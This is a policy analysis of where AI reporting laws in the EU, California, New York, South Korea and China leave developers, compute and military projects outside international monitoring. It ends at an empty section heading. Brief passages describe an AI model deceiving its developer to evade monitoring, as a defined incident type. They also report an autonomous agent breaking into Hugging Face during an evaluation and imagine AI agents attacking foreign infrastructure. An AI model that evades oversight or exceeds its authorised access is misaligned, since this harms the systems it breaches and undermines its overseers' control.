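# AI developers beyond the reach of any national reporting duty

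## Which developers have to report, and which fall outside

An AI reporting duty is a legal obligation on an AI developer to tell a public authority about its models, the training runs that produce them, or incidents in which they do harm. A US executive order of October 2023 required companies to notify the federal government of training runs above 10^26 arithmetic operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Duties in the European Union, South Korea and California have since taken effect, and New York's will take effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers have aimed nearly all of these duties at the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given date and the few companies that train them.

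Governments could build international monitoring of AI on top of these laws. Developers would report to an authority in their own country, which would pass the data to an international body that works out who is training what. This would cost little, since national law would compel developers to report and nobody would have to install or inspect anything. But the body would not learn of developers, or their models and computing power, if no law obliges them to report or if their government keeps the reports to itself. This blind spot would be hard to notice because the data would not show that anything was missing.

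No international body yet has a right to receive developers' reports. The closest equivalent is a voluntary OECD questionnaire for companies, open since February 2025. The American state laws also make little provision for sending reports abroad. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) allows the state's Attorney General and its Office of Emergency Services to forward incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but lists no foreign or international recipient. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows the state's new AI office to forward reports at its discretion to other "governmental entities", which may or may not include a treaty organisation. Both states exempt the reports from public-records requests and give their legislatures yearly anonymised summaries, from 2027 in California and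 2028 in New York.

California's developers must post a "transparency report" on their own websites for each new frontier model, so an international body could read these reports without anyone's permission. The EU AI Act instead has developers disclose to regulators, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out. The Californian reports are fairly thin, covering the release date, languages, intended uses and, for the larger companies, summaries of risk assessments.

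Monitoring of the nuclear test ban relies on sensors rather than reports. The planned International Monitoring System has 321 stations around the world to detect shocks in the ground, sound in the oceans, low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles. North Korea never signed the treaty, but the network recorded all six of its nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017 because shock waves cross borders. An AI training run gives off no comparable signal. It uses electricity and produces heat, but so does a data centre that streams films. A monitoring system based on reports therefore depends on legal definitions, and most of what follows is about those definitions.

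### Training compute and thresholds

Most of these laws sort developers by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. For an ordinary language model, engineers use the estimate

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text comes to about 10^25 FLOP.

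Total training compute can also be calculated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run and the speed they reach in practice. An Nvidia H100, the usual reference chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. If each chip runs at 40 per cent of that speed in a real training run, ten thousand H100s need about 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, and a hundred thousand reach 10^26 in the same time.

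A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a law's duties begin. It is convenient because a developer can calculate the figure before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Its weakness for monitoring is that regulators rely on the developer's own calculation. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and must consider whether outsiders could verify that a given company falls under them. As the law stands, an authority that doubts a company's figure has no independent measurement to check it against.

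| Law | In force | Compute threshold | Revenue test | What an authority receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025 for general-purpose models | 10^25 FLOP | None | Notice within two weeks of reaching the threshold or knowing the model will reach it; serious incidents |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million | Incidents within 15 days; from large developers, quarterly summaries of risk from internal use |
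| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million | Incidents within 72 hours; from large developers, quarterly summaries and a disclosure statement |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | January 2026 | 10^26, by decree | None for the safety duties | Results of risk assessment and mitigation |

Illinois belongs with the other two American states. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how California is implementing SB 53, describes Illinois's law, SB 315, as one of those that SB 53 inspired. SB 315 adds annual independent audits of compliance from 2028, according to *United States*, Tam's survey of the new requirements, written for the law firm Baker McKenzie.

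### Who drops out at each test

A developer that has just trained a capable model has to meet every legal test before anyone receives a full set of reports.

On paper, these laws have a wide reach. New York's law applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated "in whole or in part" in the state, which covers a company in Asia whose model answers questions from Brooklyn. California's definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention location. The Korean act extends to conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market, and the EU's duties apply when a company places a model on the European market. A developer escapes if it trains, releases and sells entirely in places that impose no duty, or if it is technically within reach but has no office, assets or customers for a court to act on.

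Some reporting rules exclude AI work because of its purpose. The EU and South Korea leave out models for military or national-security use. New York exempts its accredited universities to the extent that they do academic research, as well as the Empire AI consortium, a state-backed computing project. California and New York also cover only foundation models, which must have broad training data, general outputs and a wide range of possible tasks. A company could therefore use 10^26 operations to train a model that only designs proteins without having to report to either state. The revoked federal order addressed this case by setting a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, but neither state adopted that threshold.

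**Training compute.** A run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP is five times the European threshold and half the American one. If its developer stays out of Europe, no law in the table requires the developer to report anything about it. California and New York count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original run, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. It is less clear how this applies to someone who modifies another company's model. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

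Some drafters have set the threshold by training cost instead of by number of operations. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, would cover systems whose training costs more than $100 million at US cloud prices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for an H100, and the same 40 per cent efficiency as before, that sum buys about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly below California's threshold. But if rental prices halve, a developer can do twice as much training before the bill applies.

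California and New York both set a second threshold at $500 million in gross revenue for the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue. A company below it that has trained a frontier model must still publish the basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents. It doesn't have to publish a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments, or send the state quarterly summaries of the risks from its own internal use of the model. In New York it also doesn't have to file a disclosure statement, which identifies the developer, its owners and a contact. As written, New York's law lets the Attorney General seek civil penalties for a missing incident report only from a *large* frontier developer, which leaves little to enforce the smaller company's duty to report.

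Revenue is an odd measure here because investors have put billions of dollars into laboratories that had nothing to sell. The best-known is Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024. Such a company can afford a frontier training run and still count as small. The Kill Switch Act would make the problem worse. It would cover an operator that offers a system to others only if the operator earned $500 million from that system in the previous year, which is impossible for a newly released system. The FRONTIER Act, another House bill, originally used a better test. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, it tied coverage to substantial spending on AI research and development, which a laboratory can have without any sales.

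A reporting duty needs an identifiable developer. New York's definition of a "person" ranges from individuals and companies to "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". The word "nongovernmental" excludes ministries, armed forces and state laboratories, whatever they train. The last phrase is broad enough to cover a loose collective of volunteers who train a model together over the internet, but it is doubtful whether this would work in practice. The disclosure statement requires a principal place of business and a list of everyone who owns five per cent or more, and a collective that exists as a chat channel has neither. An anonymous developer would be even harder to reach, because the authority would need to know who it was before it could demand that it identify itself.

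A company can meet all five tests above and still have nothing to report, because each duty applies only once a particular event occurs. The transparency report is due when a developer deploys a model, meaning that it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification or copying. A developer that keeps its model in-house therefore doesn't have to produce one. The European notice is due earliest, once a developer knows that a training run will cross the threshold, but it covers only models intended for the European market.

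California and New York define an incident narrowly, listing only four kinds. Two involve death or bodily injury, caused either by someone tampering with or stealing a model's weights or by loss of control over the model. Another is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the laws define as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than a billion dollars' worth of damage, in a single incident. The last is a model deceiving its own developer to get round monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

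In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during an internal evaluation, an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Nobody died and the damage was far below a billion dollars, so only the fourth kind of incident could apply, and a lawyer could argue it either way. The Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced two days after the disclosure, might not cover the breach either. It would apply to incidents outside structured testing, in systems offered to third parties, but Broadband Breakfast notes that the breach began inside a test with a model OpenAI had not released. An international body that relied on incident reports under definitions like these could have missed the best-known AI incident of the year, even though every one of these laws was written for companies like OpenAI.

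A company with $300 million in revenue could train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP in California and use it only for its own research. It would legally be a frontier developer, but it would report nothing to the state unless it had an incident of the four kinds. Californian officials have proposed changing part of this. Recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom released on 18 November would require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, and would widen incident reporting, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The legislature has yet to act on them.

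### The missing federal duty in the United States

The United States has most of the frontier developers but no federal reporting duty in force. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls, audits and outside evaluation. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) classes as voluntary both the accord and the scheme for government review of models before release that the president ordered in June.

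The accord's deadlines were announced on 3 December. The signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These deadlines do not apply to companies that did not sign. It is unclear whether the auditors would report their findings to the government. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the task force that oversees the accord, suggested in an October interview that auditors might report to company boards while officials kept the ability to check, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

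The US government has other ways to learn about models and to stop them. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu says the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two Anthropic models with strong hacking abilities. Hashim, Irwin and Ford write in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer newsletter, 4 December 2026) that a licensing bill now before the Senate would in effect formalise how the administration already handles releases. A large American laboratory may therefore feel it has little choice but to cooperate, even if cooperation is called voluntary. This hardly matters for monitoring, because officials already know these companies, and dealing with them would not reveal an unknown developer.

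Three bills would create a real duty, and none has become law:

- The FRONTIER Act is the oldest. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July, and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, as Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported. Trahan has since rewritten it, with wider incident reporting and new disclosure rules for AI systems that help to build their successors. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by the start of December, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.
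- The SAFE AI Act exists as a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican. Its sponsors' outline, in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), includes mandatory incident reporting and safety frameworks. It would also place government evaluators inside the companies, to test models before internal use as well as before release.
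- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, is the licensing bill. A developer would need approval before it could release an advanced model.

Hashim and colleagues find that all three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a system of evaluations, and a power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act is the strictest, but most of its measures would begin 18 months after enactment. Even if the president signed it in January 2027, its main duties would not start until the middle of 2028. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January has to start again in the next one, where Democrats will hold both houses.

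Passing these bills would probably shrink the blind spot less than their strength suggests. They are aimed at the developers of the most advanced models, and California already has most of those companies on its list. Under a federal law, the government would learn more about the same firms, and learn it earlier if evaluators worked inside them. The SAFE AI Act's testing before internal use would close the gap for in-house models. A federal regulator would also give an international body one American counterpart instead of several state offices. Little would change for developers abroad, government laboratories and anonymous collectives.

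### Three measures of a blind spot

These remaining developers have little in common except that they do not report, and listing them does not show how much a monitoring system would miss. Three measures help estimate that gap.

The simplest measure is the number of developers that train or modify a model above a stated level of compute and report to no authority in the system. This number means very little without the compute threshold, because far more organisations can afford 10^24 FLOP than 10^26.

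Those developers' share of world computing power is a better measure of what they could do. It is their computing power divided by the world's total, both counted in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so older, newer and non-Nvidia chips can be added together. The share is a kind of upper bound on the size of a hidden training run, since chips that are busy answering customers' questions are not training anything.

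The last measure is the lag behind the frontier, which is the number of months between a leading developer first reaching some level of capability and an unreported developer matching it. This measure has the most direct use. If the companies that report are the first to build a model that can, say, find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own, governments have that many months to prepare before an unreported developer has one too.

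Developers can rank high on one of the three measures and low on another. Ten thousand hobbyists who adapt a published model raise the count a great deal, but they hold a negligible share of the world's chips, and their lag depends almost entirely on how good the published model was. A secret government programme counts as one developer, but it might hold several per cent of the world's computing power. Its lag could be zero, in which case other developers' reports would give no warning of it.

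## Companies in states that take no part

A company can obey every law that applies to it and still be unknown to an international monitoring body because its state takes no part in the system. Most countries have no reporting duty for AI developers, so their governments would have nothing to share even if they wanted to. Other governments collect information but do not share it abroad. California's law lists no foreign recipient for incident reports, and Chinese developers file with Chinese regulators. An agreement between governments could release this information, but a state without a reporting law would first have to pass one.

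A company may have its headquarters in one country, rent chips in another and sell to customers in a third. Each government then sees only part of the business, and a participating state's law may not cover the training.

### Where the computing power is

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the AI industry, has the best current figures on computing power by country. It used customs records and domestic production data to estimate where AI chips have ended up. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, the United States has received 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10 per cent, including chips it makes itself. That leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries together.

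Suppose that every participating government passed on full information about the chips on its territory. An international system would then miss only the shares of the states that stayed out:

| States outside the system | Share of computing power missed |
|---|---|
| China | 10% |
| United States | 72% |
| China and the United States | 82% |
| Every other country | 18% |

The 18 per cent in the last row is an upper limit for the smaller non-participants, since it includes the European Union and South Korea, which already have reporting duties. If states with half of that share joined, the rest would hold 9 per cent, about as much as China alone. The system would lose at least four times as much coverage if the United States stayed out as it would if all the smaller states did.

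The American share is also growing. The United States received 60 to 63 per cent of new computing power each year from 2022 to 2024, 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's yearly figures. China received 18 per cent of the chips over the whole period but less than 10 per cent of the computing power, so the average chip there has about half the power of the average chip elsewhere.

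Older figures rest on much less complete data. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, put about 75 per cent of AI supercomputer performance in the United States and 15 per cent in China as of March 2025. The dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so the difference between its 15 per cent for China and Epoch's 10 per cent doesn't show that China's share fell. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using Epoch's data on computing clusters, treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because the data cover few sites and outsiders know little about the rest.

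ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated China's total compute in two ways. One author counted the chips that China had bought, smuggled, made or rented remotely, while another worked backwards from what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. Both arrived at roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The agreement lends the figure some support, but it could be luck, and ChinaTalk's writers are confident in their estimates only to within an order of magnitude.

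A small share of the world's chips is enough for a large training run. One per cent of ChinaTalk's figure for China is 28,000 H100-equivalents. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, these chips perform about 1.1 × 10^19 operations a second and reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about 103 days. If China holds a tenth of the world's computing power, this cluster is about a thousandth of the total. A small non-participating state could therefore host a reportable run without visibly changing the coverage figures. The figures are more useful for judging how many such runs could happen at once and how large the biggest could be.

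### What Chinese developers file at home

China regulates AI services quite heavily, but its rules apply when a company launches a service to the public rather than when it trains a model. Since March 2022, rules on recommendation algorithms have required providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people to file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. Within ten working days of launch, a provider must submit its name, the kind of service, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment.

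The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, extend this filing to chatbots and similar services and add a security assessment. Under a 2024 technical standard, the company checks the sources of its training data, filters out unlawful material, and tests the model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, many of them on politically forbidden subjects. The regulator publishes lists of registered services, so an international body could learn their names and providers without China's cooperation.

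Neither set of rules has a compute threshold, and neither requires notice before or during a training run. Officials receive any details about training with the application to launch, after the run is over. The Interim Measures also exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a company could train a very large model for its own research, or for customers abroad, without having to file anything with the regulator under these measures. Separate cybersecurity rules require network operators to report serious incidents within hours, but they apply to an AI model only if it causes a cybersecurity incident.

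China could conceivably shift to compute thresholds. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) lists a draft Chinese AI law among the texts that tie scrutiny to training compute. Under the rules of 2022 and 2023, however, an international body would receive no advance notice of a training run even if China shared its entire register.

### How far China's best models trail

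If a monitoring system covered American companies but not Chinese ones, how far the Chinese companies lag behind the frontier would matter more than China's share of chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the American lead at about six and a half months, according to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a market commentator's survey of other people's estimates. The think tank estimates that the Americans use about 16 times as much training compute, which alone would imply a lead of about 13 months. Chinese companies close roughly half of that gap through distillation, training their models on the outputs of American ones.

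If American developers reported a dangerous new ability as soon as they found it, other governments would have perhaps half a year before a Chinese company matched it. That lead time would grow towards 13 months if American companies prevented distillation of their models. It would shrink if Chinese companies obtained more chips, or if they were keeping better models than the ones they release.

Comparisons based on user preferences show a smaller gap. In March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 points on Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous answers, and the best Chinese model scored 1,464. Under the usual formula for such ratings, borrowed from chess, a 39-point difference means that voters prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. Stanford's AI Index reports the gap as 2.7 per cent, but a percentage difference in points means little on this scale.

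Voters mostly judge how helpful and well written an answer is, so their votes are weak evidence of whether a model can break into a power company. Heffernan also reports that a joint American and British assessment found that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had significantly weaker cyber capabilities than the newest American models. The warning time for hacking may therefore be longer than the general figure.

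### What the US-China dialogue has produced

China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on 聯合新聞網, the website of Taiwan's United Daily News.

During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington the same month, the United States and China agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

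In November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also describes plans for a direct alert channel for serious incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The governments scheduled another round of the dialogue for 27 November.

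Bessent later told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that this understanding does not appear in any written statement from the summit. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

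The incident channel is the most useful of these results for monitoring, but it is more like a telephone line than a reporting system, because each government decides whether to call the other after something has gone wrong. It may be most valuable for preventing misunderstandings. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who imagines AI agents from one country breaking into sensitive infrastructure in the other. The first country's government would then need a way to assure the other that it had not ordered an attack.

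The same article quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asks whether an incident would mean a stolen model, a break-in that used AI, or a market crash, and who would answer the call. Even with good answers to both questions, neither country would learn through the channel about a training run that had gone smoothly.

The United States and China have announced nothing that obliges them to exchange developers' filings. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future. VOA reports that Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. An international system that began under these conditions would include neither country and would miss about 82 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The dialogue could still grow into something stronger. The presidents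 expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### Training in somebody else's country

Country shares show where chips are, but the companies using them may be in other countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* notes that companies can use many large systems remotely through cloud services.

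Moonshot may be an example. Its accusers allege that it trained partly on restricted American chips in third countries such as Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded, and the public evidence does not settle the matter. But the alleged arrangement is feasible, and it shows how a training run could involve several countries without a duty to report it to any of them.

Suppose a Chinese company rents a cluster in Thailand to train a model. Thai officials can see a data centre that uses a lot of electricity, but they have no particular reason to ask what a tenant is training. The Chinese regulator learns about the model if the company launches it to the public in China. American officials may know who imported the chips without knowing who rents them a year later. If the company never offers the model in Europe, California, New York or South Korea, it need not report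 the training run under their laws.

As of April 2026, US export controls generally allowed Chinese customers to use cloud computing outside China, according to Epoch AI's work on chip smuggling. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules, and exporters now need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. This should make it harder for foreign companies to build new clusters for Chinese tenants. But existing clusters remain, and an export licence does not by itself require anyone to report what they later train on the chips.

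Some of these clusters may be large. Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit trade. C4ADS also found a network of owners who may have ties to China. If each H100 and its share of the server cost $40,000, that sum would buy about 115,000 H100s, enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in roughly 25 days. The chips would count towards the shares of the countries where they are located, even if every user were Chinese.

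A reporting duty on data centre operators would help, because an operator knows who pays for a large block of chips. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) explains that facilities abroad fall under local law, and that host governments may be able to compel companies to disclose data. The paper treats this as a risk for American companies, but the same power would let Thailand or Malaysia demand information about large training jobs. ChinaTalk's writers want the US government to impose a similar duty on cloud companies, through "Know Your Customer" checks like those banks carry out.

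The United States could cover much of the market on its own with a reporting duty. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and American law can bind them wherever their data centres are. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent then, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). A duty on the five American owners would reveal the foreign customers who rent their computing power, including Chinese ones, but it would not cover a company like Megaspeed.

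### How far a law reaches through its market

The European Union tries to regulate foreign developers through their sales in the EU. A foreign provider whose model falls under the AI Act must appoint a representative there, so that regulators have someone to contact. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

This works well on a company with many European customers and poorly on one without any. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, by Epoch AI's estimate, so most of them probably have little European income to lose. Chinese companies that publish their models' weights also reach European users without an office or sales team there. And any developer can choose to stay out of the European market. Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models from the EU in 2024, citing the unpredictability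 of European regulation.

It is harder to say whether the EU AI Act covers a model that a company uses only internally. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it, and a company might never release a stronger model, especially one that helps develop its successor. The Act does not explicitly mention this situation. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) concludes from the text that the Act arguably covers a good deal of internal use. Pistillo wrote the memorandum for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour.

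Pistillo's argument depends on the Act's distinction between a model and an AI system, which is roughly the product built around a model. The Act covers providers that put a system "into service", which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A company that gives its European staff an in-house assistant could therefore qualify without selling anything. Pistillo examines three other ways the Act could apply: the company may have placed the system on the market, it may be located in the EU and use the system, or people in the EU may use the system's output.

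The Act excludes models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development (Article 2(6)), as well as research, testing and development before a system goes into use (Article 2(8)). Pistillo therefore reads the Act as covering internal use unless research is the only purpose. A model that helps scientists design experiments might be exempt, but it would presumably lose the exemption once the personnel department also started using it.

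The main difficulty is that the relevant article covers putting *systems* into service, but covers general-purpose *models* only when they are placed on the market. The duty to notify regulators about a model above 10^25 FLOP is one of the rules on models. Under a recital, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, a model inside a company's own system can count as on the market. This does not apply if the model is used only for internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo himself calls the question open. His reading looks stronger for ordinary duties on systems than for the notice that a monitoring body would most want.

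Even on the broadest reading, the Act applies only where there is some connection with Europe. If a company trains a model in Texas or Shenzhen, uses it only in its offices there, and never sends its output to the EU, none of the four routes seems to apply. Opening a Paris office where staff use the model might bring the company under the Act. The Act requires providers of models that will go on sale in Europe to assess risks throughout the model's life, including before release. A company that keeps an equally capable model out of Europe can have no duties to European regulators.

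### Chips as a reason to join

A government that wants other states to join can offer them something they need. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes offering advanced chips. He models this on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and keep access to civilian nuclear technology.

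Belfield proposes that each state legally require companies to give notice of frontier training runs, report on the use of large data centres and submit models for testing. An International AI Agency would then check whether each state's rules and enforcement met a common standard. A "Secure Chips Agreement" would give the agency leverage by allowing only states with certified regulation to import the most advanced chips. Within each state, a developer that refused oversight would likewise be unable to accumulate enough chips for a frontier run.

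He would introduce the chip agreement in stages. First, every advanced chip would get a unique identity and an entry in a register. Inspectors would then track chips from owner to owner and randomly check that they were still at their registered locations. Later, features built into the chips could help with verification. In the last stage, exporters would tie supply to the agency's findings. Even the early stages would help with monitoring, since the register would show when many chips had moved to a state that reports nothing.

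The plan is plausible because so few companies can make these chips. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list, whereas many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, so most states have no alternative supplier. The offer should therefore work best outside the United States and China, in the countries that hold the other 18 per cent of computing power. These include the countries that host foreign tenants.

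China makes its own chips and can build data centres without anyone's certificate, but its production is still small. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't obtain foreign memory chips. Only about 26 per cent of the advanced chips made by SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer, work properly, against 90 per cent at Taiwan's TSMC, according to figures Heffernan cites in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, McGuire argues that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that export controls should stay.

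Exclusion from the chip market can keep China behind the frontier without keeping its developers below a reporting threshold. Huawei's best chip has roughly half the computing power of an H100, so about 56,000 of them could reach 10^26 FLOP in 103 days if they ran as efficiently as H100s. China can therefore stay outside the system and still train models that any participating state would want to know about, although they would probably not be the best in the world.

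Beijing also seems willing to forgo better foreign chips for the sake of independence. Regulators have told new data centres with state funding to use only domestic AI chips, according to two sources who spoke to Reuters. Bessent describes a "paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200, the best chip it can buy under licence. But the smuggling of better chips and their rental in Southeast Asia show that Chinese companies still want them, so an offer of newer ones might be persuasive. HeadTopics reports that Trump has suggested the United States could sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. If those sales go ahead without any reporting condition, the United States will have given up much of what it could have offered in exchange for reporting.

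The proposal gives the United States no comparable incentive to join, since it designs most of these chips and controls their export. If every smaller state joined to secure its supply while the United States and China stayed out, the system would cover only 18 per cent of the world's AI computing power. If the United States also joined, coverage would rise to 90 per cent, even without China.

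## State-run and military projects

The coverage figures above assume that any government that joins the system reports on every chip in its territory, including those its own armed forces and laboratories use. Most AI laws would not collect that information. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that exclusions for defence and national security recur across the countries it covers. Governments often regulate AI in these areas through unpublished rules, so an outsider who finds no rule cannot tell whether one exists.

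### What the European exclusion covers

The EU AI Act's exemption for military AI is narrower than people often say. Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to AI systems in so far as they are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It also does not apply to systems outside the EU whose output is used in the EU only for those purposes, and it does not affect member states' powers over national security.

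The word "exclusively" makes the exclusion depend on a system's purpose, whether the user is a ministry or a private company. For example, the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* say the Act does not apply when a private operator identifies people in real time for an intelligence agency. A company that offers such a system for police work as well as national security has to comply, because law enforcement is not an excluded purpose. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

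Products also move between military and civilian users. The EU AI Act's *Recital 24* covers the main possibilities:

| Situation | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A supplier offers a system only for military use | No |
| A supplier offers one system for both military and police use | Yes, and the supplier must comply |
| A police force borrows a military system | Yes, and the police must make sure it complies |
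| An army uses a product sold to civilians | Not to the army's use |

Even temporary civilian use brings a military system within the scope of the EU AI Act. But someone has to notice that use, and the new user may know little about how the developer trained the system. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, ask what guarantee there is that anyone would comply. According to Besliu (2026), in *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, no EU institution has the authority to track AI systems funded by the European Defence Fund after their projects end.

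The exclusion covers AI *systems*, whereas the duty to notify regulators of a training run above 10^25 FLOP applies to general-purpose *models*. The drafters seem to have chosen this wording deliberately, since the research exclusions in the same article cover "AI systems or AI models". *Top 10 impacts EU AI Act obligations general purpose models* also quotes a recital that calls for a clear distinction between the two. On a literal reading, a contractor that sells a general-purpose model to a defence ministry has placed it on the market and must notify regulators if its training passed the threshold, even if the ministry is the only customer.

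The contractor could reply that the Act does not affect national security powers, and that it makes little sense to exempt a military chatbot but not the model inside it. The literal reading is at least defensible, but it would cover fewer projects than it might seem to. A ministry that trains a model and keeps it for its own defence work never places it on the market, so it would have nothing to report under either reading.

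The exemption for private companies could also fail in court. In *The AI Act National Security Exception*, Vogiatzoglou (2024) points out that in 2020 the Court of Justice limited the national security exception to purely governmental activity. The AI Act also exempts private companies, which arguably contradicts that ruling. If the court applied the same limit here, contractors, but not ministries, would lose the exemption. That could matter a good deal, since security agencies may lack the money and expertise to build such systems without industry.

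### Government bodies and contractors under American state law

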